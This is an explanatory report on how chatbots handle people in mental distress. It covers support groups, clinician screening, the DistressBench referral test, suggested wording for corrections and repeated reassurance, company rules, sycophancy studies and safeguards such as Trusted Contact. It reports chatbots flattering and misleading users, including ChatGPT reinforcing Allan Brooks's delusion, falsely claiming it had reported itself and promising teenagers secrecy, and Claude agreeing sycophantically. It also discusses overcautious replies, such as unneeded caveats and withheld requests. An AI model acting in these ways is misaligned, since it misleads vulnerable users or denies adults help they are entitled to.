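Agreement between chatbots is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies train them on much of the same text and they can make the same mistakes. Suppose one chatbot gets 10 of 100 medical questions wrong. A second chatbot with the same error rate will get only about one of those 10 wrong if its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. If it repeats half of the first chatbot's mistakes, it will confirm five wrong answers. A doctor looking at the patient's scan has information that neither chatbot has.

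For someone with OCD or health anxiety, consulting a second chatbot can also become another form of checking. Switching chatbots, like regenerating a reply, lets them keep asking until an answer confirms their doubt. Even if the second answer is comforting, they may wonder whether the first was right and ask a third chatbot to settle the disagreement.

Before asking, the user can decide what they would do after each possible answer. If the woman will phone the clinic in the morning whatever a second chatbot tells her, she doesn't need to ask it. Someone who already has a clear answer and still wants to ask again probably needs help with the anxiety more than with the fact. This is a rule of thumb that no study has tested.

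### Support from people who have been through it

James recognised his own experience when he read about Brooks in The New York Times. He sent the article to friends, who replied with sympathy. They had known he was excited about an AI project but not how far it had gone. He then joined the Human Line, the support group Brooks helped to found, and both men now moderate it.

The group has around 200 members according to NPR, and about 400 according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*. Some are recovering from a delusion or an intense attachment to a chatbot, and others are relatives. They talk by text on Discord and in group calls. The Hustle reports four video meetings a week, with about 20 people attending in total. The group began vetting new members after defenders of AI trolled its early meetings.

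The group's privacy matters because, according to one member who spoke to Futurism, people who post about their delusions on open forums are often told the delusions were their own fault. Relatives value the group too. Marie, whose mother has grown close to a chatbot, told NPR that she no longer worries that her husband and friends are tired of hearing about it.

James says people in the group disagree with him and take time to reply, which ChatGPT didn't do. Some of the disagreement is painful. People who have only recently given up a belief may still speak of their chatbot with reverence, which can upset someone whose marriage ended over a chatbot. James thinks these encounters help people like him see where their beliefs could have led.

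The moderators say the group doesn't replace therapy. Nobody has measured whether members recover faster than other people, and those who found it unhelpful have probably left and are less likely to talk to reporters. Its future is also uncertain. Etienne Brisson, who founded the wider Human Line Project, funds the group with money from his earlier businesses and told The Hustle he could do so for about another year and a half. The project also works with lawyers who are suing AI companies, including on Brooks's case, so it isn't a neutral source on what chatbots do.

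A group focused on delusions and attachment would suit James better than it would suit the man who worries about his colleague. The other man might do better in a group for people with OCD, provided its members know not to answer the question he keeps asking. Discord members are available at all hours, partly to stop people going back to a chatbot, and someone seeking reassurance could easily start using them as they used the chatbot.

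### How clinicians can ask about chatbots

*The Parallel Consultation* finds that many psychiatric patients use AI and few tell their clinicians, although it's not yet known whether this makes their care worse. Zaboski and colleagues suggest that patients may feel ashamed, be unaware of the risks, or think their AI use is too ordinary to mention.

People who don't mention suicidal thoughts can also be in danger. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29. She had confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. No one can know whether a direct question would have changed this, but a therapist who never asks about suicidal thoughts has to rely on the patient to mention them.

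The American Psychological Association tells clinicians to ask patients about their chatbot use, and two proposals from September 2026 suggest how. In one, *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy*, Brenner, Gutwald and colleagues (2026) suggest that the clinician first mention that many people use chatbots for information, support or decisions. The clinician then asks whether any have been important to the patient, "helpful, unhelpful, or mixed", and whether the patient would like to discuss them. This wording makes it as easy to report a good experience as a bad one. The clinician also doesn't demand to see private conversations and explains that answering is voluntary.

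Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, suggest five areas to explore:

- how the patient uses AI
- why they use it
- how attached they are to it
- whether it affects their grip on reality or their safety
- how it affects their daily life

They compare these questions to routine ones about sleep or alcohol, which don't imply that the patient has a problem. The number of questions should depend on the patient, since someone who summarises lecture notes with ChatGPT needs far fewer than someone who spends hours a day with an AI companion.

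Both sets of questions are untested proposals. Their main advantage is that they focus on what the chatbot does for the patient. If a therapist asked the man with the colleague only how long he spends on ChatGPT, he could truthfully answer "ten minutes a day", and the discussion would probably end there. The therapist would learn much more by asking what he wants to know and how long the answer satisfies him.

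Patients can also raise the subject themselves. Samaritans suggests using a chatbot to prepare what to say to a professional or someone they trust, which gives the chatbot conversation a natural end.

### How well chatbots refer people to help

A referral is a chatbot's suggestion that the user contact a particular person, professional or crisis service. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), an October article in TIME, reports on research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. The research appears to be a test that the company Scale AI published that month.

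*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. For each conversation, AI drafted a checklist, and a clinician revised and expanded it. An item might require the model to recognise a possible suicide attempt or name a particular crisis line. Three AI judges then decided by majority vote whether the model's final reply met each item.

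Models were better at avoiding harm than at giving practical help. With items weighted by importance, the median model met 94.5% of those on avoiding harmful content, 82.5% on recognising distress, 70.3% on resources and 46.0% on calming the situation.

The main result is that models missed at least one resource item in 35.3% of the conversations in which they met every item on recognising the crisis. The rate was 15.9% for the best model and 69.6% for the worst.

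Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the cases where a model missed an item and found that 94.5% of the conversations still included some route to human help. Applying the remaining 5.5% to the 35.3% suggests that models recognised the crisis but never pointed to anyone in roughly 2% of cases. More often, the advice was generic or incomplete, or the model mentioned a service early on and left it out of the final reply. Saying that chatbots "frequently fail to refer" is fair if a referral has to meet a clinician's standard, but it could mislead readers into thinking that chatbots usually offer no route to help.

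The models also recognized less than TIME's summary implies. They met every recognition item in 36,337 of about 53,500 scored conversations, or 68%. In the rest, they missed at least part of what the clinician wanted them to identify.

The scores favour long replies. The top model, Muse Spark 1.2, wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and it fell from first to seventh when scores were adjusted for length. A safety plan takes space, but someone in crisis may not read 747 words. The conversations were also simulated, conducted in English and based on American services. Nearly every checklist called for a resource, so the test can't measure how often models give crisis numbers to people who don't need them.

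### When professional help is hard to get

"Seek professional help" can be useless advice to someone who has already tried. According to Samaritans, more than half a million people referred for NHS talking therapies in 2025 never reached the top of the waiting list. In the United States, the American Psychological Association says there are too few providers and the system discourages them from accepting insurance. It also notes that some people distrust health services, feel ashamed or want to solve their problems alone.

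Mind's *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 60% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health in the past year did so instead of using formal support. They preferred AI (31%), couldn't get formal support (18%) or found that it didn't meet their needs (11%). Mind presents these figures as shares of the 60%, but they add up to exactly 60, so they are probably shares of all the users surveyed. If so, about half of those who used a chatbot instead of formal support did so because they preferred it, and nearly a third because they couldn't get formal support. Yet 84% of respondents considered it important to have human support alongside AI.

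*Unsupervised AI chatbot use may unintentionally reinforce psychiatric symptoms* (Dolan, 2026) describes a paper by Javad Abbasi Jondani, a clinical psychologist, who argues that a chatbot's comfort can lead people to put off treatment while their condition gets worse. This is plausible for people who could see a therapist next week. But someone at the bottom of a two-year waiting list has no treatment to put off, and telling them only to stop using the chatbot could leave them without any support.

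The objection is a good reason to make referrals more specific, not to give them up. For a crisis, the American Psychological Association wants immediate, clear contact details for services run by people, with links the user can click. Rein and colleagues add that the service must be right for the user's location. Beyond a crisis, a useful referral would probably also include:

- why this person or service suits the problem
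- what it costs and how long the wait may be
- what happens on the first call, and who will find out about it
- an alternative if the first option is closed, unaffordable or unacceptable
- something to do in the meantime

These additions are inferences, but they address the common reasons people don't call. Someone who fears losing control of what happens next may be more willing to try a listening service after learning when its volunteers share information. The NHS says they do so only if they are very worried or think the caller is in immediate danger. A teenager whose home is unsafe needs an adult other than a parent to turn to.

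For the man with the colleague, "consider speaking to a therapist" doesn't explain how to find one or what to say. If he lives in England, he can refer himself to talking therapies online without seeing a GP, according to Adrian James, NHS England's medical director for mental health, in *Do not rely upon AI chatbots for mental health support at Christmas* (Newton, 2025). A chatbot could tell him that, suggest he mention that he asks for reassurance every night, and name exposure and response prevention as a treatment to ask about if the assessment points to OCD. While he waits, he could tell his sister what he has been doing and ask her to keep him company on a bad evening without saying whether she thinks he was rude.

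## What should an assistant say to someone who is shaken or stuck?

The woman with the scan report and the man with the colleague may get help from a clinic or a therapist in the morning, but tonight each is waiting for a chatbot's next reply. The chatbot should correct a mistake in her case and stop reinforcing a habit in his.

There is little research on exactly what an assistant should say. Neither of the two large trials of general-purpose chatbots compared ways of correcting an error or handling a repeated question. Any suggested wording is therefore an inference from how errors, reassurance and delusions work, supported in places by developers' rules for their own models.

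### Repairing a mistake

A good correction has six parts.

| Step | What the assistant does | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Say what was wrong | Names the exact false statement | The user having to guess which claims still stand |
| Correct it | Gives the right information | An apology that leaves a frightening gap |
| Say how sure the correction is | Explains what it rests on and what the assistant can't see | One overconfident claim replacing another |
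| Take responsibility | Admits the mistake in a sentence, without mentioning a "misunderstanding" | The user doubting their own memory, or having to comfort the chatbot |
| Deal with any action already taken | Asks whether the user has told anyone or changed any plans | Harm that continues after the correction |
| Acknowledge the upset | Recognises briefly what the mistake put the user through | The user feeling foolish for having been frightened |

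The assistant should check the disputed claim first, because retracting a true statement to please the user would be a second mistake. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written rules for its models, allows an assistant to sympathise with a user's opinion but not to change its own position solely to agree.

When the woman objects that her doctor never mentioned cancer, a poor reply would be "I apologise for the confusion! You're right, it isn't cancer. It's wonderful that you're so proactive about your health." The new claim is true, but she has no more reason to believe it than the old one. "Confusion" could imply that she was the one confused, and the compliment is out of place after such a fright.

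A better reply would be: "I was wrong to say that this phrase means cancer. It normally describes a harmless cyst. I've now checked that on a hospital website, but I can't see your scan, so I suggest reading the phrase to your clinic in the morning. I also had no reason to suggest that you misheard your doctor. Have you told anyone or changed any plans because of what I said? If so, I can help you put that right. I'm sorry I gave you something so frightening to read at midnight."

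The sympathy comes last because the correction will comfort her most. OpenAI tells its models to begin mental health conversations by acknowledging the user's feelings, which suits someone who came to talk about them. The assistant should also change the order if something is more urgent. If she had stopped taking a medicine because of the false alarm, it should deal with that first.

How much doubt an assistant should express depends on the stakes as well as the odds of being wrong. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose these are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 when the question is about a film's running time. If the assistant has a 90% chance of being right, a confident answer scores 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 on average,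 and a hedged one scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8. For a claim about cancer, suppose a hedged wrong answer scores −5 and a confident wrong one −50. The confident answer now averages 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 50 = −3.2, and the hedged one 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. The assistant is equally sure in both cases, but it should hedge only about cancer. If it hedged about everything, users would learn to ignore its warnings.

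An apology must also not claim or promise anything the assistant can't do. ChatGPT told Allan Brooks that it had reported itself to OpenAI, which it couldn't do. "This won't happen again" is also untrue, because apologising doesn't retrain the model, and so is "I'll remember that" if the memory feature is off. OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. An honest assistant would explain how users can report a conversation themselves. Anthropic, for example, takes feedback through thumb buttons in its Claude app.

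### Answering a question for the fifth time

The man with the colleague has no false statement to correct, so his assistant needs a different sequence:

1. **Answer a real question once, and properly.** A vague first answer gives him a good reason to ask again.
2. **Notice the repeat.** The assistant should check whether anything has happened since, so that it doesn't dismiss a new problem as an old worry.
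3. **Name the repeat gently.** It should describe what has happened in the conversations and leave any diagnosis to a clinician.
4. **Leave some uncertainty standing.** A final, perfect reassurance would teach him that certainty is available if he keeps asking.
5. **Ask what would help.** This keeps the conversation open for support after the assistant has stopped answering the question.

The assistant could easily get the fifth reply wrong in two ways. It could answer more forcefully: "You weren't rude at all. I'm 100% certain he's forgotten it." The assistant can't know that, and the user will probably doubt it by tomorrow. Or it could refuse to engage: "This appears to be OCD. I can't provide reassurance. Please contact a mental health professional." This diagnoses him and turns him away when he is already anxious.

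A better reply would be: "We've talked about this remark on four other evenings, and it sounds as though nothing new has happened. Have I got that right? If so, I'd rather not answer again, because the relief doesn't seem to last. Neither of us can know for certain what he thought, and it's uncomfortable to go to bed not knowing. What would make tonight easier, apart from an answer?"

The reply restores some of the friction that exposure treatment relies on, and it gives him a reason he can check against his own experience. He may still write back, "So you do think I was rude." The assistant can answer that it would have declined at this point whatever it thought of the remark. This has to be true, because if it declined only when it thought he had been rude, he could infer its opinion from the refusal.

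He might feel less rebuffed by this if he had agreed to it beforehand, while calm, by saying something like "If I ask about this again, remind me that we've been through it." The assistant would still need access to the earlier conversations, and in Lazzaro's informal test, ChatGPT didn't reliably keep to such an agreement.

### Responding to a false belief

Someone with a delusion may feel real terror even if its supposed cause doesn't exist. OpenAI's rule is that the assistant should affirm the emotion without affirming or escalating an ungrounded belief.

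OpenAI gives the example of a user who believes that television newscasters can read their thoughts. If the user seems calm, the assistant in OpenAI's sample reply suggests that minds can find meaningful patterns in coincidences. It also asks about times when the newscasters did not mention what the user was thinking, which invites the user to look for evidence against the belief. If the user is stressed and asks why the newscasters are targeting them, OpenAI considers the same reply inadequate because it overlooks the distress. In the preferred reply, the assistant does not give reasons, says that such experiences can be a symptom of stress, and suggests talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts.

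Another OpenAI sample is firmer. A user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and the assistant flatly denies that this is possible, then offers breathing and grounding exercises. A clear denial may steady someone who still has doubts, but a person who is certain might conclude that the assistant is part of the plot. The reply is also long, with several headings and lists, which is a lot to read in a panic. It is unclear which approach works better, and the answer may depend on how firmly the person holds the belief.

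The assistant should also avoid helping with plans that depend on the belief. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who feels incredible after two nights without sleep wants a flight to Iceland the next day to "connect the final dots". In the recommended reply, the assistant mentions the lack of sleep and suggests resting and talking to a professional or someone close, but doesn't search for flights. Similarly, it should talk with the man who suspects his neighbours about how frightened he is, without helping him log number plates.

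Painful beliefs about oneself need similar care. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes the character and values Anthropic wants its model to have, discusses a person whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily tell them that nothing could have been done. It can point out that hindsight gives a clarity they didn't have at the time, and that their grief shows how much they cared. An assistant could answer the woman who thinks she ruins everything in a similar way: "You forgot her birthday, and I can see you feel terrible about it. That's one thing that went wrong, and it doesn't explain the job or the relationship."

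### "You're treating me the way my ex did"

Suppose a woman has told an assistant that her former partner used to deny things he had said. The assistant advises her to text her sister, then twenty minutes later claims it never suggested this. She writes that it is treating her exactly as he did.

"I would never treat you like that. I care about you" is a poor reply because the assistant is denying what happened and asking her to trust its intentions instead. "It sounds as though your past is affecting how you see this conversation" may be worse. Her past may well have made the denial hurt more, but the assistant would be treating her accurate observation of it as a symptom.

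A better reply would be "You're right. I suggested texting your sister, and then I said I hadn't. That was false, and my earlier message is still there if you want to check. After what you've told me about him, I can understand why this hit hard. Would you like to go back to the question about your sister, talk about what this brought up, or leave it for tonight?"

The assistant admits to one specific act and doesn't judge the former partner, whom it knows only from her account. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses telling someone that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them as an example of the overconfidence Claude should avoid when it has heard only one side.

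Her comparison could also be wrong. If the assistant only declined to promise that it would never leave her, it should say so kindly and not confess to cruelty. A false confession would be another confident error and could frighten her more than the original reply did.

### What the companies ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules that cover many of these situations. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the new constitution in January 2026 and uses it directly in training, including to rank possible responses. The table compares the constitution with the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec.

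| Subject | OpenAI | Askell and Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| White lies | Forbids them, even to make someone feel better | Forbid them too |
| Doubt | Asks for it whenever it should affect what the user does | Ask the model to convey no more or less confidence than it has |
| Distress | Asks for acknowledgement and, where appropriate, further support; rules out diagnosis and unrealistic reassurance | Ask for attention to long-term wellbeing without paternalism |
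| Reliance | Rules out relationships that undermine the user's wish or ability to connect with people | Accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection |
| Risky personal choices | Asks for a brief mention of the concern, then respect for the decision | Allow concern, but ask for respect for the decision |

The two documents differ more in how binding their rules are. OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. The rules on self-harm, delusions and real-world relationships are at the top, so a company that builds a companion app on OpenAI's models can't switch them off. The rule against lying has a lower rank, and an explicit instruction can override it. The rule on expressing uncertainty is a guideline, the lowest level. Askell and Carlsmith want honesty to work almost as an absolute limit, and they don't let companies that build on Claude have it give users false information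 that could deceive them.

Anthropic's rules therefore offer the woman with the scan report stronger protection in principle. But leading models from both companies often guess when they don't know the answer, so a model may not express doubt even when its rules call for it.

OpenAI relies heavily on sample replies, while Askell and Carlsmith mostly prefer judgement to fixed rules. They worry that training Claude always to recommend professional help, even when this isn't in the person's interest, could teach it to care more about protecting itself than about the person. OpenAI also opposes referring people automatically. One of its examples of a bad reply to a suicidal user opens by saying the assistant isn't a therapist and encouraging the user to find one.

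Rules about honesty don't resolve the case of the man with the colleague. Each reassurance he receives is truthful, so the bans on white lies and unrealistic reassurance don't apply. Under OpenAI's rule on personal choices, the assistant could mention the repetition, but if he replied, "I know, just tell me again", the assistant would seem to have to comply. Askell and Carlsmith's test gives a better answer, because although he wants reassurance at midnight, he might not endorse a month of it if asked during the day.

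### How well models follow the rules

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, in October 2025 after consulting more than 170 mental health experts, and measured the effect on difficult conversations in three ways.

| Type of conversation | Cut in undesired replies in real traffic | Cut found by clinicians | Acceptable replies in automated tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
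| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The columns for traffic and automated tests compare the update with the August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians' column compares it with GPT-4o. OpenAI also used the same guides to teach the model and to track its progress, which may be one reason the gains in the automated tests look so large. The clinicians' ratings are a more independent check and still show a clear improvement, although the clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of replies, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

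In late 2025, Anthropic tested its own models in simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, each with several exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. These results show that training can change how a model replies to people in distress. Anthropic has since released newer models, so the results don't show how current chatbots will reply.

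*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports a somewhat later test of how well models follow OpenAI's rules as a whole. It used 596 prompts written with help from AI, and GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The overall score gives little idea of how a model treats someone who is asking the same question for the fifth time, because the prompts are short, deal mostly with everyday situations, and average fewer than three for each of the 225 rules.

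The personal guidance study covers conversations closer to the ones that trouble people. Anthropic took a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and used a classifier to find about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness was the largest topic, at 27%, followed closely by careers. Relationships made up 12%.

Another automated classifier checked for signs of sycophancy, such as Claude backing down when challenged or praising ideas more than they deserved. It flagged 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. By these figures, relationships accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations. In some of the relationship conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, or helped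 users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't. People pushed back more often in conversations about relationships (21%) than in those about other subjects (15% on average). So someone who disputes a reassuring answer because they are anxious may get a less reliable answer in response.

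Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial relationship conversations for training. For each scenario, the model produced two replies, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed the constitution. Anthropic then tested the new models on real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. It gave each model the start of the conversation as though that model had written the earlier replies, which makes changing course harder. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too.

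One user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy, but the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Opus 4.7's answer is a good example of pointing out a pattern without agreeing with the user's self-criticism.

The new training may not account for all of the improvement, because much else changes between one model and the next, and Anthropic makes no causal claim. The test conversations also came from users who had chosen to send feedback. Since the study used only transcripts, Anthropic couldn't tell what people did with the advice or whether it helped them.

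### Warmth and dependence

The case for warmth is that frightened people are more likely to keep talking, and to mention what really worries them, if the reply is kind. But warmth may also make a chatbot easier to depend on. The British trial offers some evidence of this, since signs of possible dependency were slightly more common with a warmer AI.

An assistant should be warm towards the user without presenting itself as someone who needs them. OpenAI's preferred reply to a lonely user is sympathetic and offers to talk about what is on their mind or something else. In its example of a bad reply, the assistant wishes it could hold the user and tells them how happy their conversations make it. A person who fears abandonment may find the second reply more comforting and have a harder time leaving.

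Even the better samples have weaknesses. When a user says they prefer AI to people, OpenAI's recommended reply encourages human contact, but it also says "I can be here anytime" and ends with a question. This invites somebody who talks to ChatGPT every night to keep talking. OpenAI later addressed a related habit by updating GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to use fewer teasers, such as "If you want…".

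Pushing people towards friends can also hurt those who have none, who may hear "You deserve connection" as a reproach. Anthropic found that some users had turned to Claude because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Askell and Carlsmith propose that Claude give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. For an isolated user, that might mean asking who they used to enjoy talking to.

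### Disagreeing without losing the person

Therapists call a strain or break in their relationship with a client a rupture. A therapist who causes one by challenging a client too bluntly can try to repair it at the next session. But a chatbot user can close the app and open a more agreeable one, so an assistant may do no good by saying something true in a way the user can't bear to hear.

Anthropic has seen this trade-off in its own models. In late 2025, it gave three of them a broad set of older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, and checked whether they changed course appropriately. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, but reduced this tendency in Opus after finding that it could feel excessive to users. Anthropic hadn't selected the conversations for bad replies, so some may have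 needed little correction, and the other 90% of Opus's responses weren't necessarily failures. Opus did well on Anthropic's main sycophancy test, so a model that avoids flattery from the start of a conversation can still have trouble correcting it midway through one.

In OpenAI's example of a user who insists that the Earth is flat, the assistant states the scientific consensus and adds that it isn't there to persuade them. This compromise is enough when little depends on the belief. It wouldn't have been enough for Brooks, who was warning security agencies about an imaginary discovery. When someone is about to lose money, sleep or a marriage because of a belief, the assistant should repeat its disagreement in the same calm words whenever they propose to act on the belief. One good reply is unlikely to be enough, since a single safer reply improved SIM-VAIL's simulated conversations only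 modestly.

### Adults who don't want protecting

Many people dislike cautious replies because they find them cold, or feel that the assistant has decided they are ill because they said they were upset. OpenAI's own updates give this complaint some support. The company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026 and more measured in February. In March, in response to user feedback, it reduced the "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI changed the tone three times in six weeks, which suggests that the right tone is hard to find.

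User feedback isn't enough to tell whether an assistant responded well, either. The man with the colleague might complain if his assistant stopped reassuring him, just as the Reddit user complained about the crisis links. But the man's assistant would have had evidence of a harmful habit, while ChatGPT seems to have treated an angry but accurate person as a patient.

Askell and Carlsmith suggest imagining two newspaper reporters, one writing about harm done by AI assistants and the other about preachy, paternalistic assistants. A good reply should not embarrass the company in either article. They also say that an unhelpful answer isn't automatically safe, and that assistants should avoid excessive warnings and condescension about people's ability to make informed decisions.

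One of OpenAI's examples arguably fails this test. A user who is fed up with their job and plans to leave the next day asks for a resignation letter. The recommended reply reminds them that they are saving for a home and suggests alternatives before drafting anything. The reminder is useful, but an adult who asks for a letter should probably get it, along with a sentence about the savings, since they can still decide not to send it.

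The request for a flight to Iceland is different because the user hasn't slept for two nights and may be manic. A person in that state may later regret a decision that felt obviously right, and booking a flight is harder to undo than drafting a letter. The assistant has better grounds for stepping in when it sees a sign of danger, such as the lack of sleep here, than when it merely thinks the plan is unwise.

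The assistant should also tell the user what prompted its concern. "You said you haven't slept for two nights, so I'd like you to talk to someone before you book" gives the person a fact they can confirm or correct, while "I'm concerned about your mental health" leaves them to guess what caused the concern. If they explain that they were working nights, the assistant should take them at their word unless something else they have said points to danger.

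## Which safeguards should surround the conversation?

Even a model with good rules sometimes writes a bad reply, so companies add safeguards around the conversation. Many start with a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories such as "possible suicidal thoughts". Some then change which model answers or what information it receives about the user, and others bring in another person.

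| Safeguard | What sets it off | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis banner | A classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts | Shows a helpline number, such as 988 | Misses hints, or appears when nobody is in danger |
| Routing | A classifier marks the conversation as sensitive | Has a safer model write the reply | The new model inherits the old conversation |
| Break reminder | Long use | Suggests stopping for a while | Short nightly visits never trigger it |
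| Memory limit | A setting or a full memory | Keeps old conclusions out of new chats | Also hides the fact that a question is a repeat |
| Safety summary | Earlier signs of serious danger | Gives the model a short note about them | The note may be wrong |
| Trusted Contact | Talk of suicide that human reviewers consider serious | Asks a chosen person to check in | Does nothing unless the user set it up |

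Most of these safeguards respond to acute danger. They would do little to help the woman with the scan report or the man with the colleague, because neither ever writes anything that sounds like an emergency.

### Why most alarms are false

When few users are at serious risk, even a fairly accurate detector can flag mostly people who are not. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 of 100,000 users are at serious risk. A detector that catches 90% of them finds 90. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900, that adds 999 people. Only 90 of the 1,089 people flagged, about 8%, are at serious risk.

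This detector wrongly flags only one safe person in 100, but there are 999 safe people for every person in danger, so only 8% of the people it flags are in danger. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens next. Showing a helpline number only briefly irritates most of the other 92%. Mistakenly emailing someone's mother that they may be suicidal does far more harm, so a company should be much surer before it sends such an email.

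Human review can raise the share of correct alerts above 8%. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms. They pass on 81 people at risk and about 50 others, so 62% of the confirmed alerts are correct. But they dismiss nine people who were in danger, in addition to the ten the detector missed.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had begun routing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. But the safer model still has to continue the conversation it receives, and it may go along with a fantasy already under way, as two models did with Allan Brooks's transcript. Routing is therefore likely to work best early in a conversation.

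### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and a more detailed help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe how it works:

1. **Enrolment.** An adult user names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings and gives that person's email address and, ideally, phone number.
2. **Acceptance.** The contact has a week to accept. If they decline or don't answer, the user can choose someone else.
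3. **Detection.** Automated systems look for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern. If they find it, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to get in touch first.
4. **Human review.** Trained reviewers assess the conversation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. **Notice.** If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, the contact receives a brief message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app.

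The notice says that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way and encourages the contact to check in. It includes no transcript or details of the chat, which probably makes people more willing to enrol but also means the contact can't tell a dark remark from a suicide plan. The sample notice tells contacts that they aren't responsible for keeping the person safe and that they should call emergency services if they fear immediate danger.

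The warning in the third step protects users from being reported in secret, because no one reviews the conversation or notifies the contact unless ChatGPT has warned the user first. But a person who sees the warning may panic or continue the conversation on another chatbot. An hour is also a long time in an emergency, which is one reason OpenAI tells users not to rely on the feature alone.

OpenAI has published no figures on how many alerts it has sent or how many were false alarms. A spokesperson claimed "good adoption" in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) but gave no numbers. Enrolment could matter more than the detector's quality. If 5% of the people in the worked example had a trusted contact, the system would alert a contact for about four of the 100 people at risk.

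People can easily miss Trusted Contact. When an NPR producer opened a new account, nothing in the sign-up process mentioned it. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested that she might be thinking of another app. The feature didn't work in voice conversations at the time, although OpenAI was working on adding it. It is also unavailable in shared business and university workspaces.

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that offering the feature to everyone before an emergency would be ideal. People in peer support groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues had asked for something similar that they could set up while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, was less sure about people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. People seriously considering suicide often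 believe they are a burden and may not want to give a friend's number to a chatbot. Sophie Rottenberg, who confided only in ChatGPT, might never have enrolled.

### A test of alerts to parents

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can also receive alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) describes a test of these alerts by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit. Its testers posed as teenagers and wrote 450 prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of these warranted a crisis resource. The system sent two alerts and repeated neither as the sensitive conversations continued.

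Two out of 251 is a slightly too harsh measure of the alerts, because a message can warrant a helpline number without warranting an alert to a parent, and one alert can cover several messages. Separate tests on more than a dozen newly linked accounts were more worrying, because conversations about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating ran for up to an hour without any alert.

OpenAI disputes the findings. It argues that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched, and that linking two accounts can take several hours while it checks the parent's identity. These checks are sensible because linking a teenager to the wrong adult could be dangerous. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alerts. It suspects that alerts depend partly on an account's history, in which case tests on new accounts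 would understate how often alerts reach real families.

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media also said that ChatGPT assured testers it wouldn't tell anybody about their conversations. This is another confident error when the user is a teenager whose parents may receive alerts. A teenager who confides because of that promise and then hears about it from their mother may not confide in anyone next time.

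### Breaks, memory and notes about risk

ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after extended use, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't include figures on how many people take one. Brooks spent more than ten hours a day chatting and would have triggered almost any reminder based on time. The man with the colleague spends only ten minutes a night, so he would trigger none. A reminder based on how often he returns to the same question would suit him better.

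Limiting memory would keep the remark about self-sabotage from coming back two weeks later, but it would also keep the man's assistant from seeing that he had asked the same question before. Users can also supply the memory themselves. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) found that some people with AI companions keep long records of the relationship in Google Docs and other outside services, partly to preserve the companion's character.

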